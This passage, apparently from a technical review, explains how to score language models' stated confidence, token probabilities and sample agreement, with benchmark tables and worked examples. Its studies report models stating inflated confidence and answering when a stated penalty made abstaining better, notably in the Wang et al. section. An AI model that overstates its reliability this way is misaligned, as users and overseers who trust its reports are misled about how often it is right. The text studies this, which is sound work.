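Favouring certain numbers worsens a model's Brier score mainly when those numbers don't match how often its answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated a confidence of exactly 100% in 68% of its replies, but only 79% of those answers were right. Stating 79% each time would have lowered the Brier score on those answers by 0.044, which is about 18 times the largest increase that rounding to the nearest 10% can cause.

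Dai and Wang found that every model they tested did better when stating its confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 than on one from 0 to 100. On their measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. The measure counts a confidence as high only if it is above a fixed cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95. Five numbers on the longer scale represent confidences above 0.95, but only one on the shorter scale does, so the cut-off may explain part of the gain. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 didn't help, as the stated confidences still clustered near the top.

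Coarse numbers are a bigger problem for anyone who has to set a threshold. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three yes-or-no tasks and found a median of six usable confidence levels. Typically, 58% of cases shared the most common level. An operator who wants people to check the least confident 30% of answers may find that no threshold selects that share. Asking for three decimal places added mostly noise and made the ranking of answers worse in all six combinations of model and task that the researchers tried.

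### Scoring phrases such as "fairly sure"

A scoring rule can't use "fairly sure" until someone turns it into a number. Wang and colleagues assigned a number to each phrase before their evaluation, so no one could choose values afterwards to improve a model's score. But the choice of numbers still affects the score. Suppose a model is "fairly sure" of 100 answers and gets 85 right. Its Brier score is 0.150 if "fairly sure" counts as 0.7, and 0.130 if it counts as 0.9.

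There are three sensible ways to make the list, and they answer different questions:

- The evaluator can put it in the prompt. The phrases then work like a coarse numerical scale, and under the Brier score the best choice is the phrase whose number is closest to the model's belief.
- The evaluator can ask readers what probability each phrase suggests to them. The score then measures how well the model's wording informs those readers, but the model hasn't agreed to their interpretation.
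- The evaluator can use the share of right answers that accompanied each phrase in a separate set of questions. This shows whether the phrases carry information, but it corrects the model's overconfidence before scoring it.

The evaluator also has to check which claim each expression of confidence applies to. "I'm fairly sure it was in the 1860s, so probably 1865" expresses two levels of confidence, and only the second, "probably", is about the exact year.

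### ConfidenceBench

The benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues applies this procedure to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 private four-option questions, which the first author wrote without help from a language model. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it.
- Calculations in which one rounding slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
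- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular Madrid kiosk on a particular day.

Each model answered every question three times. The table gives the average Brier score, its standard deviation across the three runs, the accuracy and the number of unusable replies out of 600. One person took the test once.

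| Model | Brier | Spread across runs | Accuracy | Unusable replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 0.006 | 76.0% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 0.012 | 82.7% | 0 |
| Human tester | 0.105 | – | 70.5% | 0 of 200 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 0.117 | 0.006 | 76.6% | 23 |
| GPT-5 High | 0.121 | 0.010 | 75.8% | 13 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 0.011 | 72.1% | 73 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 0.021 | 70.5% | 112 |
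| GPT-5 Low | 0.141 | 0.016 | 74.9% | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 0.001 | 69.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 0.006 | 74.5% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 0.003 | 70.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 0.005 | 67.3% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 0.011 | 69.4% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 0.005 | 60.6% | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 0.002 | 57.8% | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 0.017 | 55.3% | 0 |

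Someone who guessed at random and always reported 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse, although all five were right more than half the time. Accuracy also affects the Brier score, so the column doesn't rank the models on calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mostly reported either about 25% or more than 80%, and its confidence had little relation to whether it was right. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range and was somewhat underconfident in all four categories.

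The spread across runs understates the uncertainty, because all three runs used the same questions. Since a Brier penalty is always between 0 and 1, an average of 0.103 over 200 questions has a standard error of at most about 0.02 from the choice of questions, and probably nearer 0.015. The test can easily separate Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from the leaders, but it can't rank the top five rows. It also only weakly supports the paper's finding that more reasoning improves calibration. GPT-5 Low did worse than GPT-5 Standard by 0.024, but GPT-5 High did no better than Standard.

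The mix of questions also affects the score. If the fourth category really is unknowable, an honest guesser gets 0.1875 on it, so even a model that was certain and right on everything else would average 0.047 overall. The stronger models reported about 25% confidence on the fourth category but were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider this underconfidence preferable to overconfidence for most deployments. But the high accuracy may mean that the options contained clues to the answer, as Chandak and colleagues found in other multiple-choice tests. Outsiders can't check this because the questions are private.

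The human result comes from a single tester, who had internet access and one minute per question. The reported accuracies in the four equal-sized categories (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not the 70.5% given for the whole test, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Supporting the claim that models match people at judging their own answers would require many more testers.

### Newer models and an older finding

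Most public evidence on more recent models doesn't include stated probabilities, so it can't be converted to a Brier score. For example, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on a test of factual recall but 15th on a measure of how often models give a wrong answer when they could have declined or admitted ignorance. That suggests a tendency to overreach, but it doesn't show how confident the model said it was. Similarly, Anthropic's document on Claude Mythos 5.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", a judgment about how original the model considered its research ideas.

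In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities. This is the best-known argument for asking models directly, but it is dated. Kim and Kang used the same prompt with five newer open models, of 7 to 9 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. They measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into confidence bins. ECE averaged 0.43 for stated confidence and about 0.31 for token probabilities, the reverse of the 2023 result. Other comparisons have had mixed results, partly because researchers read the token probabilities in different ways.

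Access to token probabilities has also become more limited. Seven of the nine models that Sun and colleagues tested did not expose them. For many commercial models, the practical reason to use stated confidence is now that the alternatives are unavailable or require many repeated calls, whether or not the stated number is better calibrated.

### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

If a stated confidence reflects a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, it should help determine when the model answers. Wang and colleagues tested this with ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. As in the abstention rule described earlier, a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned nothing. The prompt stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. Answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 91% likely to be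 right at a penalty of 10, or more than 99% likely at a penalty of 100.

Neither the models' confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much with the penalty. The table shows results for five of the models on 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. To make scores comparable across penalties, Wang and colleagues divided the points by one plus the penalty, which puts the worst possible score close to −1. Never answering scores 0. In the last column, a program decided whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold.

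| Model | Average confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score, model decides | Score, program decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

GPT-5-nano reported an average confidence of about 50% but kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was high enough that only confidence above 90% justified answering. Wang and colleagues then explicitly instructed it to use its confidence when deciding whether to abstain, and almost nothing changed. Kalai and colleagues, working mostly with larger models, found that the models abstained more as the penalty rose, though still too little.

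The paper's abstract presents the unchanging confidence as a failure, but its appendix calls it desirable. The appendix is right, because a penalty doesn't alter the chance that an answer is correct, so an honest report should stay the same. The models' failure is in deciding whether to answer. Developers can work around it by letting a program apply the threshold, which improved the score of all ten models on these questions. However, all ten were so overconfident that they still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

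### Showing a model its past scores

A prompt can also contain feedback. In the logarithmic-score quiz by Fang and colleagues, the prompt for each new question includes the model's earlier answers, confidences and points, along with its running accuracy and a verdict such as "overconfident". The full method, REHEARSE, also includes an instruction to think step by step. Fang and colleagues tested each part separately on four models and three benchmarks.

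| Prompt | Accuracy | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 63.5% | 0.318 | 0.311 |
| With the quiz record | 62.6% | 0.288 | 0.279 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.176 | 0.166 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.166 | 0.130 |

The full method cut the ECE by 58%, but reasoning alone accounts for about four fifths of that. Much of the improvement came from getting more answers right. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, solved 13% of a set of school maths problems when it answered immediately and 82% with the full method. Its confidence was high in both cases, so its calibration improved largely because its accuracy did. The quiz record also improved calibration, but by less, and mostly for models that started out very overconfident. It didn't improve accuracy, and adding it to reasoning slightly weakened the separation between right and wrong answers, lowering the average AUROC from 0.692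 to 0.677.

The scoring rule seems to have mattered little. On two of the models, Fang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic score with the improper one that favours extreme reports, and the average ECE rose by only 0.011. A model trying to maximize its points would have reported much more extreme confidences. More likely, the models were responding to the evidence in the record that they had been overconfident. If so, a sentence comparing their past accuracy with their average confidence might work almost as well. Ten rounds were often enough, and a longer record could make calibration worse. With 100 rounds instead of 50, Llama's ECE on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option academic questions, rose from 0.329 to 0.382.

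## Scoring token probabilities

A confidence can also come directly from the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, without the model writing a number. Interfaces that reveal these probabilities usually return their natural logarithms, so a value of −0.105 means a probability of 0.90. Token probabilities are much finer-grained than stated confidences. But each one is the probability that the model will write something, and testing whether it also works as the probability that an answer is correct requires comparing it with graded answers.

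### Three ways to get a number

For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator labels the options with letters and reads the probability of each letter at the point where the answer should begin. Some probability goes to other tokens, such as "The", so the evaluator divides each letter's probability by the total for all the letters. If A has 0.54, B 0.18, C 0.12 and D 0.06, the total is 0.90 and A's share is 0.60. This is the probability that the model picks A, given that it picks one of the letters. The evaluator treats it as the model's confidence that A is right, assuming that exactly one option is right. If the letters' total is very low, say 0.02, nearly all the probability is on other tokens, and the evaluator should fix the prompt before trusting the shares.

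Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models were well calibrated by this method if the prompt listed the options before asking for a letter. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that probabilities normalised over candidate answers were often poorly calibrated in the older model T5. These normalised probabilities may show only how the options compare with each other. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse.

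The second method also works for free-text answers. The evaluator shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and reads the normalised probability of "True". The event being forecast is that this particular answer is correct, which is the event needed to score confidence. Kadavath and colleagues tried the method on trivia, arithmetic, school maths, programming and a word-prediction task. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probability was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and helped less with separating right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped on short-answer tasks.

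The third method multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which gives the probability of that exact wording. Long answers get a low product even when every token is likely. For example, if an answer has twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the product is 0.36.

Averaging the token probabilities removes most of this length effect, but the average isn't the probability of anything. Suppose a person's name takes five tokens. The first has probability 0.30, because the model is unsure whom to name, and the other four have 0.99 each, because they only complete the name. The product is 0.29 and the average is 0.85. If two other names follow the same pattern, the three averages add up to 2.56, though at most one name can be right and their probabilities can't total more than 1. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.78 per name, which has the same problem. An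 average may still rank answers usefully, but its value needn't match the share of answers that are correct.

| Number | Literally, the probability that the model | Offered as the probability that |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an option letter | picks this letter, if it picks any | this option is right |
| Probability of "True" | replies "True" when asked about the answer | this answer is right |
| Product over the answer | writes exactly this text | this answer is right |
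| Average over the answer | (no such event) | this answer is right |

Even for a single token, a low probability can reflect the number of plausible alternatives rather than a rejection of the answer. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model divides probability among competing continuations. In the paper's example, a small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 as the end of a sentence about what a computer is not. "Airplane" would have made the sentence true, but it had roughly 50 plausible competitors.

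### One answer in several wordings

Different wordings of one answer also compete for probability, as with "Canberra" and "It's Canberra". Suppose a model asked for the capital of France has these probabilities for its whole reply:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.55 |
| "Paris, France" | 0.25 |
| "the city of Paris" | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.10 |

If the evaluator scores only the first reply's probability, the confidence is 0.55 and the Brier penalty for a right answer is 0.45² = 0.2025. Adding the probabilities of the three wordings raises the confidence to 0.90 and lowers the Brier penalty to 0.01. The logarithmic penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.11.

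Splitting the probability makes a model look less confident than it is, which lowers the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.81 to 0.3025. This reduction doesn't make up for the higher penalty on right answers. On a large set of questions with these probabilities, 90% of them answered correctly, the average Brier score would be 0.2125 using the single string's probability and 0.09 using the combined confidence.

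The evaluator also has to decide whether to include the token that ends the reply. Two of the wordings begin with "Paris", so the first word has a probability of 0.80 (if no other reply begins with it). The model then ends the reply with probability 0.6875, so the complete reply "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 × 0.6875 = 0.55. If the evaluator leaves out the end token, the score uses the probability that the reply *starts* with "Paris", which is 0.80, and the Brier penalty is 0.04. Two evaluators could therefore publish quite different scores for the same model without noticing that they measured different events.

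A typical answer can be worded in too many ways to list. Kadavath and colleagues gave this as a reason for showing the model lettered options, since a letter has only one wording. Asking the model whether a given answer is true, and scoring the probability of "True", avoids the problem in the same way. The other solution is to sample several answers and measure how often they agree in meaning, which estimates the wordings' combined probability of 0.90.

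### Pretraining already uses a proper score

Pretraining gives good reason to expect token probabilities to be calibrated as predictions of the next token. In this first and longest stage of training, a model reads existing text and predicts each token from the ones before it. Its loss on each token is the logarithmic score of the prediction, with every token in the vocabulary as a possible outcome. The losses over a document add up to minus the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole document.

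The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so a model gets the best expected score by giving each token its probability of coming next in the training distribution. If 80% of the relevant passages repeat a popular mistake, the ideal model gives the mistake a probability of 0.8. That probability is correct as a forecast of the text, but anyone who uses it as confidence in the answer gets a Brier penalty of 0.64. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model already minimizes the expected loss.

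On most subjects, the text is right more often than that, so the two targets may be close. But wording is still a problem, because the loss rewards good probabilities for tokens, and it isn't obvious why that should produce good probabilities for meanings.

### From tokens to meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, propose an explanation. Suppose that on many questions a model gives 70% of its probability to replies with one meaning, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making all replies with that meaning slightly less likely whenever their probabilities total 70%. Lowering the total to 60% would reduce the expected logarithmic penalty by 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would lower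 its loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so it has to begin making any such improvement with its first token. It therefore needs some internal estimate of how its possible replies divide among meanings before it has written any of them, but it doesn't need to know which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues have fully proved only the link between calibration and loss. Their results for the other steps are weaker, so the explanation rests partly on experiments.

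To measure confidence, they drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, which samples in proportion to the model's own probabilities. A program or a second language model reduced each reply to a short answer and grouped matching answers. The confidence was the share of replies in the largest group, and the outcome was whether that group's answer was right. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition maths), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (difficult facts). The models came from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and ranged from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters.

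| Setting | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only, answering in a word or a sentence | Calibrated | Nearly all well calibrated, including very small models |
| Trained further to follow instructions | No reason to expect calibration | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Reasoning in writing before answering | No reason to expect calibration | Poorly calibrated on both maths sets |

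Further training can affect calibration because it often uses a different loss. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The pretrained version and a version trained further on example replies, still with the logarithmic loss, were both better calibrated than a version trained on preferences between replies, using a loss that is not a proper score.

A different part of the explanation fails when models write out their reasoning, because a model facing a hard maths problem usually can't tell what it will answer until it has worked through the steps, so it can't make the adjustment at the first token. The pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts were wrong. If the most common answer is right but only 60% of replies give it, the Brier penalty is 0.16.

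In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated, which is consistent with the theory. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the answers that appear often in text differ from the true ones. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their prompts listed the answer options.

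The good result for pretrained models has limited practical value because most people use models that have had further training. Token probabilities from these further-trained models can still be informative. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four instruction-trained models that answered multiple-choice questions immediately, without reasoning. The AUROC ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 for option probabilities, and from 0.53 to 0.65 for confidence the models stated by choosing one of ten phrases.

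Kumaran also asked the models, in a separate step, whether to give each answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right, while option probabilities predicted both about equally well. For this type of question, option probabilities therefore seem to be better evidence of correctness.

### After the model has reasoned

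A token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the model's own reasoning. Once the reasoning contains "so the answer must be Paris", the model only has to repeat the word, and "Paris" may get a probability of 0.999 even if the reasoning was doubtful. That probability measures how likely the model is to repeat its conclusion and leaves out the uncertainty about reaching it.

Damani and colleagues measured this on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They averaged the probabilities of the answer tokens from a model trained to reason and rewarded only for right answers. The model was right 63% of the time. The last two rows of the table show the scores from giving every answer the same confidence.

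| Confidence | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer probability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Always 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Always 63% | 0.23 | 0 | 0.50 |

The answer probability had a Brier score barely better than that of claiming certainty every time, yet it had the highest AUROC of the methods Damani and colleagues compared on this test. Nearly all the probabilities were close to 1, but those of right answers tended to be slightly higher, and AUROC depends only on their order.

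Other studies have had the same difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) had a preregistered plan to compare token probabilities with stated confidence, but found that naming an answer in the reasoning strongly biased the probabilities that followed. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidences computed from token probabilities were mostly above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and their calibration worsened as the reasoning went on. This was partly due to the formulas used to turn the probabilities into a confidence.

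*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning usually worsened the calibration of a probability-based confidence measure, in one case raising its ECE from 0.047 to 0.200. For one small model identifying pets, however, reasoning lowered the ECE from 0.301 to 0.161. This measure was the best calibrated of three in 13 of 16 settings without reasoning, but agreement among sampled replies was best in 13 of 16 with reasoning.

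One response is to read the probabilities earlier. For two of the question sets, Kumaran cut off each model's reasoning at 95% of its length and asked for the answer there. This avoids the final answer line, but it can't help if the conclusion already appears in the reasoning. Another response is to show the model only the question and its answer, and read the probability of "True". This removes the sentence the model would otherwise copy, but also any evidence in the reasoning that the answer is right.

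### Temperature scaling

If probabilities are too extreme but in roughly the right order, an evaluator can rescale them. Temperature scaling divides each log-probability by a number *T* and then normalises the results so that they add up to 1. For probabilities *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the new value for option *j* is

*x*ⱼ^(1/*T*) / (*x*₁^(1/*T*) + … + *x*ₙ^(1/*T*))

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. At *T* = 2.5, for example, 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.57, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.09. Kadavath and colleagues found that using *T* = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of a model trained on human feedback, on three tests. They warned that more intensive training might cause distortions that no temperature could correct.

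The evaluator chooses *T* on questions with known answers, then applies it to a separate test set, because choosing it on the test questions would make the score look better than it should. A proper score is the natural criterion for choosing *T*. Sun and colleagues fitted their temperature by minimising the logarithmic score, while Kumaran minimised ECE, which isn't a proper score and depends on how the evaluator sets the bins.

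Temperature scaling never changes the top option on a question. With two options, it also can't change the order of the confidences across questions, so the AUROC stays the same. With three or more, it can change that order, because the scaled confidence also depends on how the model divided the rest of its probability. Suppose the probabilities are 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 on one question and 0.60, 0.40 and 0 on another. At *T* = 2, the top confidences become 0.47 and 0.55, which reverses their order.

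A single temperature also can't correct every error. With two options, raising it moves a confidence of 0.99 towards 0.5 but never below it. If only 40% of those answers are right, the evaluator needs a more flexible adjustment, such as replacing each confidence with the share of held-out answers with similar confidence that are right. For the HotpotQA results, even replacing every answer probability with 0.63 would have cut the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.23, and an adjustment that kept some of the ranking could have done better.

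Rescaling a model's confidence cannot add information to it. In an example from Dey and colleagues, a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 80% are right. The rest all confuse minutes with hours. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16 and makes the calibration perfect. The remaining 0.16 comes from errors that anyone could predict by looking at the units, but no formula applied to the confidence can separate them from the correct answers, because every answer has the same confidence.

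A temperature fitted on trivia may be wrong for legal questions. Evaluators should therefore publish the scores before and after temperature scaling, along with the temperature and the questions used to fit it. The score before scaling measures the model's own probabilities, while the score after scaling includes the effect of a correction that users may not have.

### Which models still reveal their probabilities

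In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they had turned reasoning off. Developers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. An evaluator can therefore get probabilities from the first three models, but only for answers given without reasoning, which may differ from the answers users see.

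Anthropic lets developers use Claude models with software written for OpenAI's interface. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, this service ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves their field in the reply empty. A developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reports that those two Google models returned no log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

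Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read every token's probability. Some hosting companies also return probabilities, but usually only a limited number. DeepInfra's *Log Probabilities* describes an interface that gives the probability of each generated token and of up to 20 top alternatives at that position. If an option letter isn't among the 20 likeliest tokens, the evaluator knows only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed, and so at most 0.05. Recording it as zero would make the logarithmic penalty infinite if that option were correct.

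## Scoring agreement among repeated samples

An evaluator who can't see a model's token probabilities can still estimate how likely it is to give an answer, by asking the same question many times:

1. Take the answer that needs a confidence, such as the one a user saw.
2. Draw *N* further replies to the same prompt, each in a separate call.
3. Group the replies by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer.
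4. Use the share of the *N* replies that match the scored answer as its confidence.

If 7 of 10 replies say Canberra, the confidence is 0.7, and the evaluator scores it like any other.

### How often the model says it, and how often it is right

The share of samples that give an answer estimates how often the model gives it. This frequency equals the chance that the answer is correct only if the model is calibrated in this sense, as Nakkiran and colleagues found for most pretrained models that answer directly. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a confidence of 1 and receives the full Brier penalty of 1. More samples don't lower the penalty, because they only estimate the same frequency more precisely.

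Repeated samples often agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 participants in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The average Brier score was 0.42, worse than the 0.25 from reporting 50% confidence every time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini scored better, at 0.32, because it was slightly more accurate and its samples agreed less.

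A smaller check on Claude models had a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. A few questions may have faulty answer keys, which would make the models look worse than they are. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that repeated errors stay as frequent or become more frequent as models get larger.

Sampling from a second model is only a partial remedy. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got 15 of the same questions wrong, and on 10 of them they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as their preferences for certain letters would explain. Those preferences are also a problem. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority choice had the same content in every order on only 56% of questions. It is therefore better to shuffle the options for each sample and count agreement on content rather than letter.

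Some researchers use agreement among samples as the target that a confidence should predict, rather than as the confidence itself. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call a stated confidence faithful if it matches the model's agreement with itself, which they distinguish from matching its accuracy. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) adjusts confidences to predict whether a fresh sample will agree, which needs no answer key. A proper score against either target measures how well the confidence predicts the model's own behaviour, so a model that always repeats the same error and reports 100% would get a perfect score.

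### The cost of a small sample

Suppose the model gives the scored answer in a true share *s* of its replies. The share observed in *N* fresh samples averages *s*, with variance *s*(1 − *s*)/*N*. The outcome *y* doesn't depend on those samples, so the expected Brier penalty is

(*s* − *y*)² + *s*(1 − *s*)/*N*

The second term is the penalty added by not knowing *s* exactly. For a true share of 0.7 and ten samples, it is 0.021, the same as the variance of a success rate measured over ten attempts when the true rate is 0.7. This term doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

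| True share | 2 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 0.7 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 0.021 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Meteorologists have the same problem when they run a weather model several times from slightly different starting conditions and report the share of runs that predict rain. *On the effect of ensemble size* (Ferro, Richardson and Weigel, 2008) gives this formula and shows how to correct for the problem.

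The increase in Brier score from using few samples can change a ranking, because it is close to zero for a model that nearly always repeats itself. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time. One is calibrated, giving its answers with a true share of 0.7, and the other is overconfident, with a true share of 0.8. With unlimited samples, their Brier scores would be 0.210 and 0.220. With three samples each, the scores are 0.280 and 0.273, so the overconfident model ranks higher.

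The correction is to subtract an estimate of the extra cost from each penalty. If *r* is the observed share, the estimate is

*r*(1 − *r*)/(*N* − 1)

The divisor is *N* − 1 because *r*(1 − *r*) is, on average, only (*N* − 1)/*N* of the true value. For 7 matches in 10, the estimate is 0.21/9 = 0.023, which lowers the penalty for a right answer from 0.090 to 0.067. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* proved that the corrected score is lowest on average when the samples come from the true distribution, whereas the uncorrected score usually favours overconfident sampling. The correction requires at least two samples.

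Corrected penalties are meaningful only as averages. For example, a right answer matched by 9 of 10 samples gets 0.01 − 0.09/9 = 0, the same as one matched by all 10. The corrected average estimates the score with unlimited samples, which nobody can draw, so it is the right figure for comparing models tested with different numbers of samples. If a product will draw five samples per question, the uncorrected score at *N* = 5 describes the noisy shares its users will get.

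### Counting an answer as its own support

The formulas above assume that the *N* samples are separate from the scored answer. If the evaluator draws ten replies, scores one of them and includes it in the count, that answer always has at least one match. An answer with a true share of *s* then has an expected share of *s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*. With ten samples, a true share of 0.7 becomes 0.73 on average, and a true share of 0.1 becomes 0.19.

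Always scoring the majority answer has a larger effect, because the most common answer in a small sample often leads partly by luck. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options. In five samples, some option must appear at least twice, and the most common one has an average share of 0.50 but is right only a quarter of the time. The expected Brier score is 0.264, compared with 0.1875 for reporting 25%.

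An evaluator who wants to score the majority answer can choose it with one batch of samples and measure its share in another. Scoring single answers needs only one batch, because the evaluator can score each reply against the others and average the penalties. With ten replies, each has nine others to match, so *N* is 9 in the formulas.

Stopping early also inflates the share, which makes the share a poor measure of confidence. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the replies agree. It used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, with no loss of accuracy, so it is a good way to choose an answer. But if an evaluator stopped after three samples whenever all three matched, and otherwise drew ten, an answer with a true share of 0.7 would get an average share of 0.77.

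### When every sample agrees

If all ten samples match the scored answer, its confidence is 1, and the logarithmic penalty is infinite if the answer is wrong, just as it is for a stated 100%. The penalty is also infinite if no samples match, giving a confidence of 0, and the answer is right. Ten matching samples are weak evidence of certainty, since an answer the model gives 90% of the time will match all ten 35% of the time.

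Clipping would keep the penalty finite, but the floor would be arbitrary. A better method is to add one imaginary match and one imaginary mismatch to the counts. With *k* matches in *N* samples, the confidence becomes

(*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2)

Ten matches in ten give a confidence of 11/12, or 0.917. The logarithmic penalty is then 0.087 if the answer is right and 2.48 if it is wrong. Fifty matches in fifty give a confidence of 51/52, or 0.981, and a penalty of 3.95 for a wrong answer. The largest possible penalty therefore depends on the number of samples, so researchers should report that number with any score they publish.

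This formula follows from the prior belief that every true share of matches from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Someone who starts from that belief and sees *k* matches in *N* samples should expect the next sample to match with probability (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 2). With no samples, the formula gives one half.

When all ten samples match an answer, adding one match and one mismatch to the counts gives an estimate of 11/12 for how often the model would repeat it. This estimate assumes that every true share of matches is equally likely, in which case all ten samples would match on only one question in eleven. Real models often don't fit this assumption. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) drew ten samples on each of 2,000 questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and all ten were right on 48% of them. For a model this consistent, 11/12 is too low. Adding half a match and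 half a mismatch instead gives 0.955. The evaluator can choose the amount to add that gives the best logarithmic score on a separate set of questions.

Smoothing also affects the Brier score. If an answer's chance of being right equals its true share of 0.7, using ten samples adds a penalty of 0.021 without smoothing and 0.016 with it. If both are 0.99, the added penalty is 0.001 without smoothing and 0.007 with it. The *N* − 1 correction applies only to the raw shares. Neither adjustment helps when a model reliably repeats a mistake.

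### Turning semantic entropy into a probability

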